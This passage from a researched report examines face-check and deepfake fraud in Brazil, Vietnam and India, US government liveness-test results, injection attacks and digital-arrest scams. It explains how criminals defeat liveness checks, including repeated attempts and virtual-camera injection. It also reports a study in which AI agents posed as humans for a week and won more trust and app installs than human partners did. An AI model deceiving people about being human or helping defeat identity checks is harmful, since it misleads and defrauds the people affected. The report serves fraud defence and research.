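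Some state court judges have upheld loans where the selfie was consistent with other records, typically the customer's identity document, the time and place of the approval, the device and internet address used, and a transfer of the loan to the customer's own account. Others have cancelled loans where the bank had little besides the photograph. Their reasoning is sensible even if nobody faked anything, because a selfie can show that a woman held up her phone without showing that she knew she was borrowing money. Callers who ask for a "confirmation selfie" exploit this weakness.

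Deepfakes make a selfie even weaker evidence, because it may no longer show even that the customer was there. They also let a dishonest borrower claim that somebody faked her face. Additional records, such as those showing where the money went, help with both problems. If the money went to an account the customer had used for years and she then spent it, her claim of a deepfake looks doubtful. The bank's case looks much worse if the money went to an account opened the same morning with the same selfie.

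The Brazilian state of Paraíba went further, with a law that makes lenders obtain a handwritten signature from elderly people who take out credit by phone or online. The Supreme Federal Court upheld the law in December 2022. The requirement prevents a remote impostor from borrowing with a false face alone, but a dishonest agent can still forge a signature or mislead the person signing. It also takes the convenience of remote borrowing away from older people who live far from a branch.

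Missing proof of agreement appears to be a much larger problem than face-check fraud. Brazil's social security institute suspended 250,000 payroll-loan contracts held by one bank for lack of documents showing that the pensioners had agreed, according to the senator who chairs a congressional inquiry, quoted in Correio Braziliense (2026). That is more than 80 times the number of accounts reported in Operation Face Off. The suspension was an administrative decision, not a court ruling, and a missing document does not prove fraud.

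### Vietnam's face check for larger transfers

The face check in Brazil protected a login, but Vietnam also uses one to approve individual payments. The State Bank of Vietnam, the country's central bank, issued Decision 2345 in December 2023, and it took effect on 1 July 2024. It requires customers to pass a face check to transfer more than 10 million dong (about $390) at once, or when their transfers for the day exceed 20 million dong, VietNamNet reported. Nguyen writes in *Biometric authentication required for transfers exceeding VND10 million from July* that a one-time passcode is enough below those amounts, and that the rule also covers e-wallet top-ups and followed large losses from bank accounts.

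The rule also requires customers to pass a biometric check before their first payment in a banking app and before paying from a different device. This should help most against account takeover, because a thief with a stolen password will usually be using another phone.

The bank also needs a reliable picture for comparison. One method in the rule is to match the customer with the biometric data in the chip of their identity card, according to LuatVietnam's *Decision 2345/QD-NHNN 2023 methods to ensure secure online payments* (2023). VietNamNet reported that banks must also compare a customer's face with their chip card when the customer opens an account. A thief would therefore have to get past the card check to register his own face under somebody else's name.

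Early official reports were favourable. Five days after the rule took effect, a deputy governor said transactions were running smoothly, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Adding one more protective shield to better protect customers using banking services* (2024). By 26 September, banks had collected biometric data for about 38 million accounts, and the head of the central bank's payment department credited the rule with helping to curb online fraud, according to DNHN's *Significant drop in fraud cases following nearly three months of biometric authentication* (2024).

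The rule may well have reduced fraud, but these statements came from the regulator that wrote it and covered less than three months, which gave criminals little time to adapt. Police later said that the laundering in Vietnam's best-known case of AI-made faces also began in September 2024.

### The laundering ring of 2025

In early June 2025, Vietnamese police announced a case against a ring that had allegedly used AI-generated videos to approve transfers of gambling money. *Vietnam police crack down on first-ever money laundering case involving AI* (Dinh, 2025) described it as apparently the first such case in the country. Police arrested 14 people, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M*, which cites the newspaper VN Express.

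The ring hired people in Vietnam to open bank accounts, into which gamblers paid their stakes. A suspect in Taiwan then moved the money between accounts, using computers connected to banking apps. Transfers of 10 million dong or more needed a face check. For these, the suspects played AI-generated videos of the account holders' faces, so the holders did not have to be present, according to Việt Nam News' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*.

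Police had frozen more than 500 accounts when they announced the case. They estimated that the ring had laundered over 200 billion dong ($7.8 million) a month, and over one trillion dong ($39 million) between September 2024 and April 2025. These figures are rough, since eight months at the monthly rate would come to 1.6 trillion. *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*, from the state news agency's VietnamPlus, also gives one trillion dong as the total bet through more than a million gambling accounts. Either way, the figure measures money that passed through the accounts, not money stolen using false faces.

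The reports differ on some basic facts. Dinh attributes the case to police in Thai Binh province, and Biometric Update to police in Ninh Binh. VietnamPlus calls the suspect in Taiwan the ringleader, while Biometric Update says the leader came from Hanoi. The ring may have had one organiser abroad and another in Vietnam, as VietnamPlus suggests. None of the reports explains how the videos reached the banks' software or how often the checks rejected them.

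The account holders opened the accounts willingly, for money. The reports do not establish how much they knew about the gambling or whether they agreed to the videos. But a ring that hires people can ask them for face recordings, which would be far better material than a picture from social media.

AI probably helped the ring mainly by saving labour. The videos let a few people at computers operate hundreds of accounts without having to reach the right account holder for every large transfer, possibly in the middle of the night. The ring still had to recruit a real person for each account.

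Laundering on this scale also doesn't require AI. In June 2026 police acted against another ring, which had hired Vietnamese citizens to register SIM cards and open accounts for online gambling. The ring moved more than one trillion dong through 266 accounts in just over two months, according to VnEconomy (2026). That is about as much as in the earlier case, in roughly a quarter of the time and with about half as many accounts. VnEconomy doesn't mention AI or explain how the ring dealt with the face checks. The accounts' limits of one to three billion dong per transaction may have mattered more than any software.

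That same month, police in Lao Cai province detained three people in a case about recruiting citizens to rent their bank accounts to online fraud rings, DTiNews reported. Criminals have less need to steal accounts if they can rent them.

### GoldPickaxe and stolen face recordings

Criminals in the region were stealing face data before Vietnam's rule took effect. In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, malicious phone software that collected face recordings and identity documents and intercepted text messages. Its makers, a group Group-IB calls GoldFactory, disguised it as apps from local banks and government bodies. Group-IB's technical report, which the malware catalogue Malpedia dates to 15 February 2024, shares the name *Face Off* with the Brazilian operation but is unrelated to it.

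The criminals wanted to get into bank accounts protected by face recognition. According to FutureCIO's *First iOS trojan stealing users' face discovered* (2024), they used AI face-swapping services to turn the stolen recordings into deepfakes. Thailand and Vietnam were using face recognition for logins and payments by then, which made their bank customers attractive targets. Victims can't change their faces as they could a stolen password, and when they follow an app's instructions for a face scan, they give the criminals a video made under much the same conditions as a bank's own check.

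There is less evidence of actual losses. Tech Wire Asia (2024) wrote only that criminals "could" use the technique to enter accounts. Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* linked the iPhone version of GoldPickaxe to victims in Thailand and cited a news report of a Vietnamese victim. In a later profile of GoldFactory, the company said more firmly that the group deployed GoldPickaxe in both countries. Group-IB sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but it also has unusually good access to the software.

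The group has since moved into other countries. According to Group-IB, it spread fake versions of Indonesia's tax app from July 2025 to January 2026, backed up by phone calls and timed for the tax season. In July 2026 a Bangladeshi government security team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, warned banks and identity services of an "active resurgence" of GoldPickaxe, including a more advanced Android version (*GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe*, 2026). The warning shows that the software was still in circulation, but not how many people lost money.

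### Impostors and willing account holders

The Vietnamese ring used the correct faces, so a stricter face comparison would not have stopped it. Detection depended on the liveness check and on confirming that the images came from a genuine camera. Those checks would not stop the Brazilian lookalikes, so catching them depends on a stricter face comparison.

The two kinds of fraud also differ in who might report them. A victim of impersonation can complain after discovering an unfamiliar loan or login, and then has an interest in helping the bank. Alerts, access histories and blocks on new accounts are therefore useful in Brazil, provided the criminal does not control them. A hired account holder has good reason to ignore an alert. He may also hand over his passcode and phone, so adding more factors to the login does little to stop the fraud.

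A perfect liveness check would still inconvenience a laundering ring, because the account holder would have to be available for each large transfer. But the ring could pay him to do that too. The bank's best evidence would then be account activity, such as hundreds of new accounts passing large sums to one another, or one computer operating many of them.

The two problems can occur in the same country. OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Vietnamese police dealt with a group that allegedly used AI face-spoofing software to enter and trade more than 1,000 bank accounts. This AI-generated summary describes the account holders as victims and says the group "manipulated victims' phone cameras", which may mean an injection attack. If so, Vietnam's banks face both problems and cannot tell from a successful face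 check which one they have. VietNamNet reported that Vietnamese authorities now plan to inspect banks' biometric checks more closely and that police have advised businesses to invest in deepfake detection.

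## What United States government tests found about liveness checks

Police in India, Brazil and Vietnam allege that people got past face checks, but they have not said how often those checks stopped people. The best public measurements come from the United States, where the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial identity-checking software with paid volunteers, genuine documents and deliberate fakes. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally assessed 41 entries, and their results varied widely. The tests did not include injection attacks.

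### How the Rally works

Many online services verify new customers by asking for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Software then has to decide whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie matches the photograph on it, and whether a real person was in front of the camera. The Remote Identity Validation Rally tested each of these checks in a separate track at the Maryland Test Facility. According to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*, the Transportation Security Administration, a DHS forensic laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the programme.

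The matching track used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The liveness track used 645, according to Paravision (2026), a company that took part. Both tracks used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22.

For each measure, DHS set a "threshold", the minimum at which it considers a system effective, and a stricter "goal". In the liveness track, for example, a system could reject up to 5 per cent of genuine people and still meet the threshold. The goals included an average transaction time of no more than 20 seconds and a user satisfaction rate of 95 per cent.

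DHS published the results under aliases and left companies to decide whether to identify themselves. Most of those with good results did so in press releases. A bank can therefore look up who did best, but not whether its own supplier did badly.

### Matching faces and checking documents

Face matching was the strongest of the three. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals. But three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine people to their own documents. Some failures happened before the software compared any faces, because it could not properly crop the photograph out of the document.

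The best systems almost never confused two random people. Paravision's system made 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons, Mobile ID World reported. But a criminal can choose whom to impersonate, so DHS also compared people with similar demographics. In those comparisons, the median system made false matches about 11 times as often, and only seven of the 16 systems kept them to an acceptable level. Shufti, another company that met all the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000.

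Even that test probably understates the danger from the Brazilian fraudsters who reportedly use software to find people resembling their victims, because a demographically similar person is not necessarily a lookalike.

Results in the document track were much worse. Biometric Update judged in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* that none of the seven systems was robust, although one met every threshold. Five accepted too many fraudulent documents, and four rejected too many genuine ones. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6 per cent, accepted 13.8 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

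One system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents but accepted over 10 per cent of fakes, so a fake was more likely to pass than a genuine document. According to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a presentation by Microblink, which sells document checks, nearly half of the systems performed no better than chance.

Accounts of the test material differ. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Either way, the documents were American, so the error rates don't transfer directly to Indian or Brazilian documents. The results do support the suspicion that a lender takes a large risk by accepting a picture of a document as proof of identity, as the online lenders in the Gurugram case allegedly did. Aadhaar's face check avoids this risk because it compares the person with a photograph in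 UIDAI's database.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A liveness check can make two kinds of mistake. The missed-attack rate, which specialists call the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), is the share of presentation attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The false-alarm rate, or bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine people it rejects as attacks.

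> APCER = attacks accepted ÷ all attacks
>
> BPCER = genuine people rejected ÷ all genuine people

Either figure can be misleading on its own. A check that rejected everybody would have a missed-attack rate of 0 per cent, but no genuine user could pass it. Most checks score how suspicious an image looks, and, as in face matching, moving the cut-off usually improves one rate and worsens the other.

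The Rally's attackers used three classes of fake, according to Paravision. Class A covered cheap methods such as printed photographs and pictures replayed on a screen. Class B covered masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covered fakes that needed specialised hardware or more money. If police in Ahmedabad are right that the group played its video on a screen, the group's method was closest to class A.

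DHS tested 12 "passive" systems, which judged images that DHS staff had already collected, and six "active" systems, which took the picture themselves while a volunteer used the phone. An active system in this sense does not have to ask the user to do anything. For example, the software that the company Identy.io entered in the active group requires no gestures.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the three best results, and Identy.io's own release adds detail on its speed.

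| System | Group | Missed attacks | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% | Within 20 seconds |

Only Paravision and Idemia met every threshold. Identy.io accepted no fakes but missed the false-alarm threshold by about one percentage point. According to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), it rejected 3.4 per cent of genuine users on Android phones, so its iPhone results put it over the threshold. A bank whose customers nearly all use Android might reasonably prefer Identy.io's system to Idemia's.

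Paravision claims in its release that its system beat the best active one on both security and convenience. This is true only if "best" means Idemia's, since Identy.io's let no attacks through. Paravision also calls its software about ten times as fast, but this compares 2.3 seconds of computing with a 23-second transaction that includes the time a person takes to pick up and use the phone.

Eight of the 12 passive systems met the false-alarm threshold, but only Paravision's met the threshold for missed attacks. The next-best passive system missed roughly 14 per cent of attacks, eight times as many as Paravision's. Of the six active systems, three met the threshold for missed attacks and two met the one for false alarms. Passive systems thus generally flagged fewer genuine users by mistake than active systems did, but missed more attacks. According to Identy.io's release, several systems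 remained vulnerable to class A attacks, the cheapest kind.

### Other tests

The 2025 results look worse than those of a similar DHS test in 2024. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Only one system did so in 2025. The systems and the attacks may have changed between the tests, so the results don't show that the technology declined. Some systems also performed very poorly in 2024. One got 88 per cent of screen and printout attacks wrong, compared with 2 per cent for the median system.

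In 2024, active systems had an error rate of 9 per cent for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent for those aged 46 and over. Paravision reports that DHS again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems in 2025. An average over all adults would therefore understate the rate of false alarms for Brazil's pension app or any other service whose users are mostly old.

NIST (2023) tested passive, software-only liveness checks on ordinary two-dimensional images. The test predates the current generation of video tools and is now useful mainly as history.

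Companies that sell liveness checks more often advertise certificates from private laboratories such as iBeta. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that iBeta passes a product only if it misses no attacks, but often allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15 per cent. iBeta publishes the pass but not the false-alarm rate. The manufacturer pays for the test, and iBeta chose its own levels of difficulty because the international standard does not define any.

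These certificates don't help buyers much in choosing between good products. Paravision and Identy.io both report perfect scores on both measures at iBeta's second level, but their results differed clearly in the Rally. Identy.io's false-alarm rate was 0 per cent in the laboratory and about 6 per cent in the government test. Paravision benefits from promoting a test it did well in, but the published numbers support its argument.

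### What the rates would mean for a national system

In a system used by a whole country, a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can mean millions of wrongly rejected attempts a month. Aadhaar handled 193.6 million face authentications in July 2025. If nearly all of them came from genuine people, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would have meant about 968,000 wrongly rejected attempts that month. A rate of 4.8 per cent would have meant about 9.3 million, or about 300,000 a day.

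The calculation only shows how large an effect a small-looking difference in rates can have. Both rates come from systems that met every DHS threshold, and neither was measured on Aadhaar. UIDAI uses its own liveness software, and its users and phones differ from those in the Maryland tests.

Errors in face matching would add to these rejections. Shufti reported that its system failed to match fewer than 0.68 per cent of genuine pairs, which met the Rally's goal. At 0.68 per cent, Aadhaar would reject another 1.3 million attempts a month.

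The share of people turned away is lower than the share of attempts rejected, because most people can try again. If attempts were independent, a 4.8 per cent false-alarm rate would mean that only about one genuine person in 9,000 was rejected three times in a row. But the causes of a false alarm, such as an old phone or a dark room, tend to persist between attempts, so a small group of people probably receives most of the rejections. Repeated rejection could leave a person without their food ration.

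False alarms also make it hard to investigate attacks. Suppose that one in every 10,000 attempts that July was an attack, which would be about 19,000 attacks. A check with Paravision's error rates would miss about 330 of them and reject 968,000 genuine attempts. Only about one rejection in 50 would be an attack, and with Idemia's rates only about one in 500, so UIDAI could not sensibly treat each rejection as a suspected crime.

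### Why repeated attempts favour the attacker

An honest user needs to pass the liveness check on nearly every visit, but an attacker may need to pass it only once, as in Ahmedabad. If the system allows repeated attempts, the missed-attack rate for a single attempt therefore understates the risk.

If *a* is the missed-attack rate and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The last row of this table uses the approximate missed-attack rate of the second-best passive system.

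| Missed-attack rate | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 5% | 16% | 82% |
| 3.3% | 10% | 29% | 97% |
| 13.6% | 36% | 77% | Over 99% |

With no limit on attempts, even the best passive system would probably fail within an afternoon. If 3.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, an attacker would need about 30 on average, which would take less than 12 minutes at 23 seconds each. If each fake cost 5 rupees, a success would cost about 150 rupees, compared with the 25,000-rupee loan that police described in Ahmedabad.

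Real attempts are not independent, which could help either the defender or the attacker. A check may reject the same poor fake every time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But an attacker who finds a fake that works can use the same method on other victims, and his success rate then rises far above the average that testers measured.

The limit on attempts is therefore as much a part of the defence as the liveness check. A limit of three would let nearly all genuine users through, if their failures were mostly bad luck, while holding an attacker to a 5 or 10 per cent chance against the two systems that met every threshold. The limit works only if the system counts attempts against the claimed identity, because an attacker could get around a count kept on each phone by switching phones. However, counting by identity would let a malicious person lock someone out by failing on purpose.

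Identy.io's perfect score also doesn't prove that its check stops every attack. The 2024 exercise included roughly 1,200 attacks, and a check that missed one attack in 400 on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping them all. At that rate, a criminal group making thousands of attempts could expect several to get past the check.

### Dark rooms and different phones

Many people verify their identity at night, alone and in poor light. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested how these conditions affect false alarms. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers with the same three phone models that the Rally used, then ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. DHS paid for the study, which was separate from the Rally.

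The volunteers took pictures in up to three settings. Staff guided them in the first two, bright office light and near darkness. In the third, also well lit, they followed on-screen instructions by themselves and the app took the picture automatically. The companies had set their software for a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the researchers counted a system as acceptable if its rate stayed below 3 per cent on the phone where it performed worst.

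| Setting | Average false-alarm rate | Acceptable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 4% | 7 of 9 |
| Office light, automatic capture | 8% | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, with staff | 14% | 1 of 9 |

A few very bad systems raised the averages, and the median in near darkness was only 4 per cent. Results varied nearly as much between phones as between companies. One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66 per cent of genuine users on the iPhone and 4 per cent on the Samsung.

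All three phones were expensive when new. A national system has to work on thousands of models, many of them cheap or several years old, so the checks may well perform worse in India than they did in the Rally. Only one system passed in all three settings, but its result shows that a good check can work in the dark.

The study included no fakes, so it did not measure whether attacks succeed more often in the dark. But Howard and colleagues point to an indirect danger. Nearly all users are genuine, and they complain when the software rejects them. The software's owner may respond by loosening the settings for everyone, which would let more attacks through, even in good light and with no improvement in the fakes.

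### Injection attacks

The Rally's liveness results cover presentation attacks but not injection attacks. The test could not have measured how well the passive systems detect injection attacks. DHS staff gave the software stored images, so it had no way to check whether they had just come from a real camera.

This is the largest omission for anyone worried about deepfakes, because an injected video lacks the glare and screen patterns that can reveal a replayed one. In its release, Identy.io calls injection the "fast-growing threat" and argues that software that receives only finished images cannot protect the process of taking them. The reasoning is sound, though the company sells protection against injection.

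DHS has the same worry about the immigration interviews and identity checks it conducts by video. Common meeting software lets a participant replace the camera with a virtual one without the others knowing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*. The department was looking for technology that would warn the people on a call if this happened. Indian banks that identify customers by video call face a similar problem, since the official on the call judges liveness from a picture that may not come from a real camera.

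Europe has moved further towards a standard test. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests of presentation attacks. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that a European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, complements it by defining methods and tools for injection attacks and a way to evaluate the defences. The European specification includes tests with genuine users, so a company cannot earn a perfect score with software that rejects everyone.

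A second European document, ETSI TS 119 461, sets rules for companies that check the identity of people who use trust services, such as electronic signatures. Its latest version, updated alongside the European Union's planned identity wallet, requires them to have their injection detection independently tested under CEN/TS 18099.

*IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reported in October that Idemia's software had stopped every injection attack in a laboratory assessment, making Idemia one of a small group of face-check providers with confirmed compliance. In the Rally, Idemia had missed 3.3 per cent of presentation attacks, so a buyer needs to see both results.

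Researchers are also looking for evidence of attacks outside the picture. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) tries to catch injected video by recognising software that imitates a camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* uses other data that a phone can already record while someone takes a selfie, so an attacker would have to fake both the face and matching data. The study tested controlled stand-ins for attacks, and it describes this work as an initial benchmark, not a full evaluation under the European specification.

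In 2026, the United States was still working out how to measure these defences. That April, Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026) advertised a full-time research post at NIST on evaluating real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention.

### Unfamiliar fakes and the second round

A deepfake detector learns from examples to judge whether software made or altered an image. Its developers can train it only on fakes that already exist, but a criminal can use a tool released after that training. A high score on familiar material may therefore be a poor guide to how the detector will do against new fakes.

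Public test collections make this problem worse. Howard and colleagues warn that developers can train their software on published datasets, after which it scores better on those images than on new ones. New collections such as *FantasyID* (2025), which tests the detection of digitally altered identity documents, help researchers compare methods, but developers can train on them too. A fair test needs images that the companies have not seen, and somebody has to keep making new ones as the tools change.

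DHS announced an expanded second round of the Rally in September 2026. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, says it explicitly targets deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Applications open in stages for document checks, selfie matching, attack detection and sharing deepfake data, according to Newsroom America.

The document tests again use genuine and counterfeit cards photographed with smartphones, and DHS measures the error rates independently (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*). Five of the seven systems in the first round accepted too many conventional forgeries, so AI-generated documents could make an already weak part of the process weaker.

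The second round also has harder datasets and a benchmark for deepfake detection, according to *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026). DHS intends to repeat the tests regularly, which should show whether defences keep up with new fakes. It plans to name the companies in the third round, so a bank or government could find a supplier's poor result even if the supplier had not disclosed it.

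## Automated scams and the share of fraud that involves AI

Even a perfect face check would approve a payment that a frightened customer makes to a criminal. India's "digital arrest" scams depend on such payments. A caller poses as a police officer or another official and tells victims in their own homes that they are in custody. According to The Mainstream, callers order victims to keep the phone camera on and to move their money to "safe" accounts. The supposed arrest can last hours or days, according to Frank on Fraud's *Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (2026). India's Home Ministry has pointed out that an arrest requires physical custody, so police cannot arrest anyone over a video call.

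### Why the payment passes every check

Suppose such a caller persuades a woman who banks by phone to send money. This is authorised payment fraud, so the bank's checks correctly confirm that she is the one paying. A face scan, which Vietnam requires for larger transfers, would not stop the payment because she would pass it. If she had to cash in a deposit first, she would pass the identity check for that too.

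None of these checks tests whether she is acting freely or whether the "safe" account belongs to the police. The bank can then stop the scam only by noticing that the payment looks unusual, for example because a pensioner is sending her savings to someone she has never paid before.

She also has no good way to check the caller. Aadhaar lets a bank or a shop confirm who she is in seconds, but it gives her no comparable way to identify a man in uniform on her screen. A national identity system of this kind authenticates citizens to institutions but does very little to help citizens verify institutions.

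### What official figures say about digital arrest

Victims reported 123,672 cyber arrest scams to a national cybercrime portal in 2024, three times as many as in 2022. They reported losing about 19 billion rupees ($232 million). A member of parliament noted in a question to the ministry, *Rise in Instances of Cyber Arrest Scams* (2025), that the national crime records bureau keeps no specific data on these scams.

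India's 2025 figures for digital arrest scams conflict. ThePrint's *MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India* (2026) reported 17,264 cases for the year, a fall of 86 per cent. But *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), the Ministry of Home Affairs' answer to a parliamentary question, gave 17,718 cases for January and February alone. The question covered both digital arrest and blackmail, so the January and February count may include a wider category of cases.

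*What is Digital Arrest Scam*, a page by the investment company Kuvera, gives a total of 297,727 complaints from 2022 to May 2026. Subtracting the other years' complaints leaves about 58,000 for 2025, which is at least compatible with the count for January and February.

| Period | Complaints | Losses (rupees) | Average loss (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 0.9 billion | 23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 3.4 billion | 56,000 |
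| 2024 | 123,672 | 19.4 billion | 156,000 |
| 2025, according to ThePrint | 17,264 | 6.4 billion | 373,000 |
| 2025, implied by Kuvera's total | About 58,000 | About 12.1 billion | About 208,000 |
| January to May 2026 | 15,215 | 4.8 billion | 316,000 |

On either version, the scam has become less common since 2024. Complaints averaged about 10,300 a month that year and about 3,000 a month in early 2026. Losses fell less, from about 1.6 billion rupees a month to just under 1 billion, because the average victim lost twice as much. An official quoted by ThePrint credited awareness campaigns, including text messages and recorded warnings played before calls connect.

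The ministry's figures do not count scams that used AI separately. The officials and other sources who spoke to ThePrint described "scam farms" in Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar, with one branch gathering personal data, including Aadhaar and tax details, and another moving the money through mule accounts. They mentioned studios, which suggests people acting on a set, but not deepfakes. According to Free Press Journal's *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years*, India's telecoms regulator says most of these frauds have moved to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Investigators may therefore have little to examine beyond the victim's memory of the call.

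Video and voice tools improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, while complaints fell by about 70 per cent. If AI was making these scams easier to run, something else more than offset that effect.

Digital arrest also accounted for only about 8 per cent of the 228 billion rupees that Indians reported losing to cyber fraud in 2024. Losses in 2025 were about 225 billion rupees, and investment scams made up more than three-quarters of them, according to ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025*. Victims of investment scams usually make the payments themselves too, so stronger identity checks would not have prevented most of the loss.

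### Calls that collect a face

In June 2026 the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre warned of video calls in which the criminal wants to record the victim's face. He can later use the recording to get into an account or open a new one. The advisory was issued on 10 June, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026).

Criminals may first contact a victim through social media, a job site, a dating app or a phone call, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). They then arrange a video call, sometimes as a sham job interview, and persuade the victim to look at the screen, turn their head, blink repeatedly or speak. AI software turns the recording into a moving likeness. The advisory covered in the report warned that criminals might use the likeness to pass face and liveness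 checks, video identification by banks, and account recovery.

A job applicant who blinks and turns when asked is recording much the same movements that a liveness check requires, as GoldPickaxe's victims did. The recording should be more useful to a criminal than the still photograph that police say the Ahmedabad group animated.

Neither report of the advisory gives a number of cases. IANS quotes its cautious wording that fraudsters "may attempt" such access. The advisory also says that it reflects observed trends and does "not imply vulnerabilities or compromise of any specific organisation, platform, or service". It is better evidence of what the ministry worries about than of how often such attempts happen.

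The ministry advised people to lock their biometrics and to watch for email alerts and a sudden loss of mobile signal, which can mean that someone has moved their number to another SIM card. The Aadhaar lock would not affect a check in which a bank compares the customer with a photograph from another source.

### What people inside scam compounds say

The best evidence about how scammers use AI comes from people who have worked in scam operations. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from compounds in South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking, and 30 held more senior roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The paper is about romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship with the victim over weeks and then steers them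 into a fake investment.

From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in more detail. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their writing and draft replies based on the chat so far. Brief face-swapped video calls were also routine. Some groups were testing software that let one worker hold several conversations at once, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

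Cost was the main reason, as insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the models. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff sent the opening messages and slowly built trust, mostly using scripted text. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, which insiders considered too important to leave to software.

The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, not by random sampling. Still, it is striking that all 34 gave the same answer. If the compounds that run digital arrest scams work similarly, they may already be using AI to help with scripts and translations without any victim noticing. But holding a live call for hours is different from texting, and the interviews contain little information about it.

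Conversation is the largest part of the work in romance-baiting, so cheaper models could make it worthwhile to replace the workers even if the models were no more convincing.

### Experiments on trust and persuasion

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days, without knowing that one was an AI agent. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

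Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent installed the app for the AI agent and 18 per cent for the human. They also reported trusting the agent more. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it, but nearly everyone who had doubts during the week had dismissed them.

In a group of 22, those percentages are ten people and four people. If three people had decided differently, the gap would have halved. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so the apps may explain part of the difference. Ten other volunteers dropped out before the end.

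The experiment shows that a model could keep up a false human identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models available in late 2026. But the volunteers had agreed to talk every day, so the models didn't have to hold a stranger's attention as a scammer would. It is also much easier to persuade someone to install a free app than to hand over their savings.

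A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

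AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. On a 100-point scale, it moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these two increases, not the numbers of donors. The share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher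 with AI, and most of the gain came from donors giving more.

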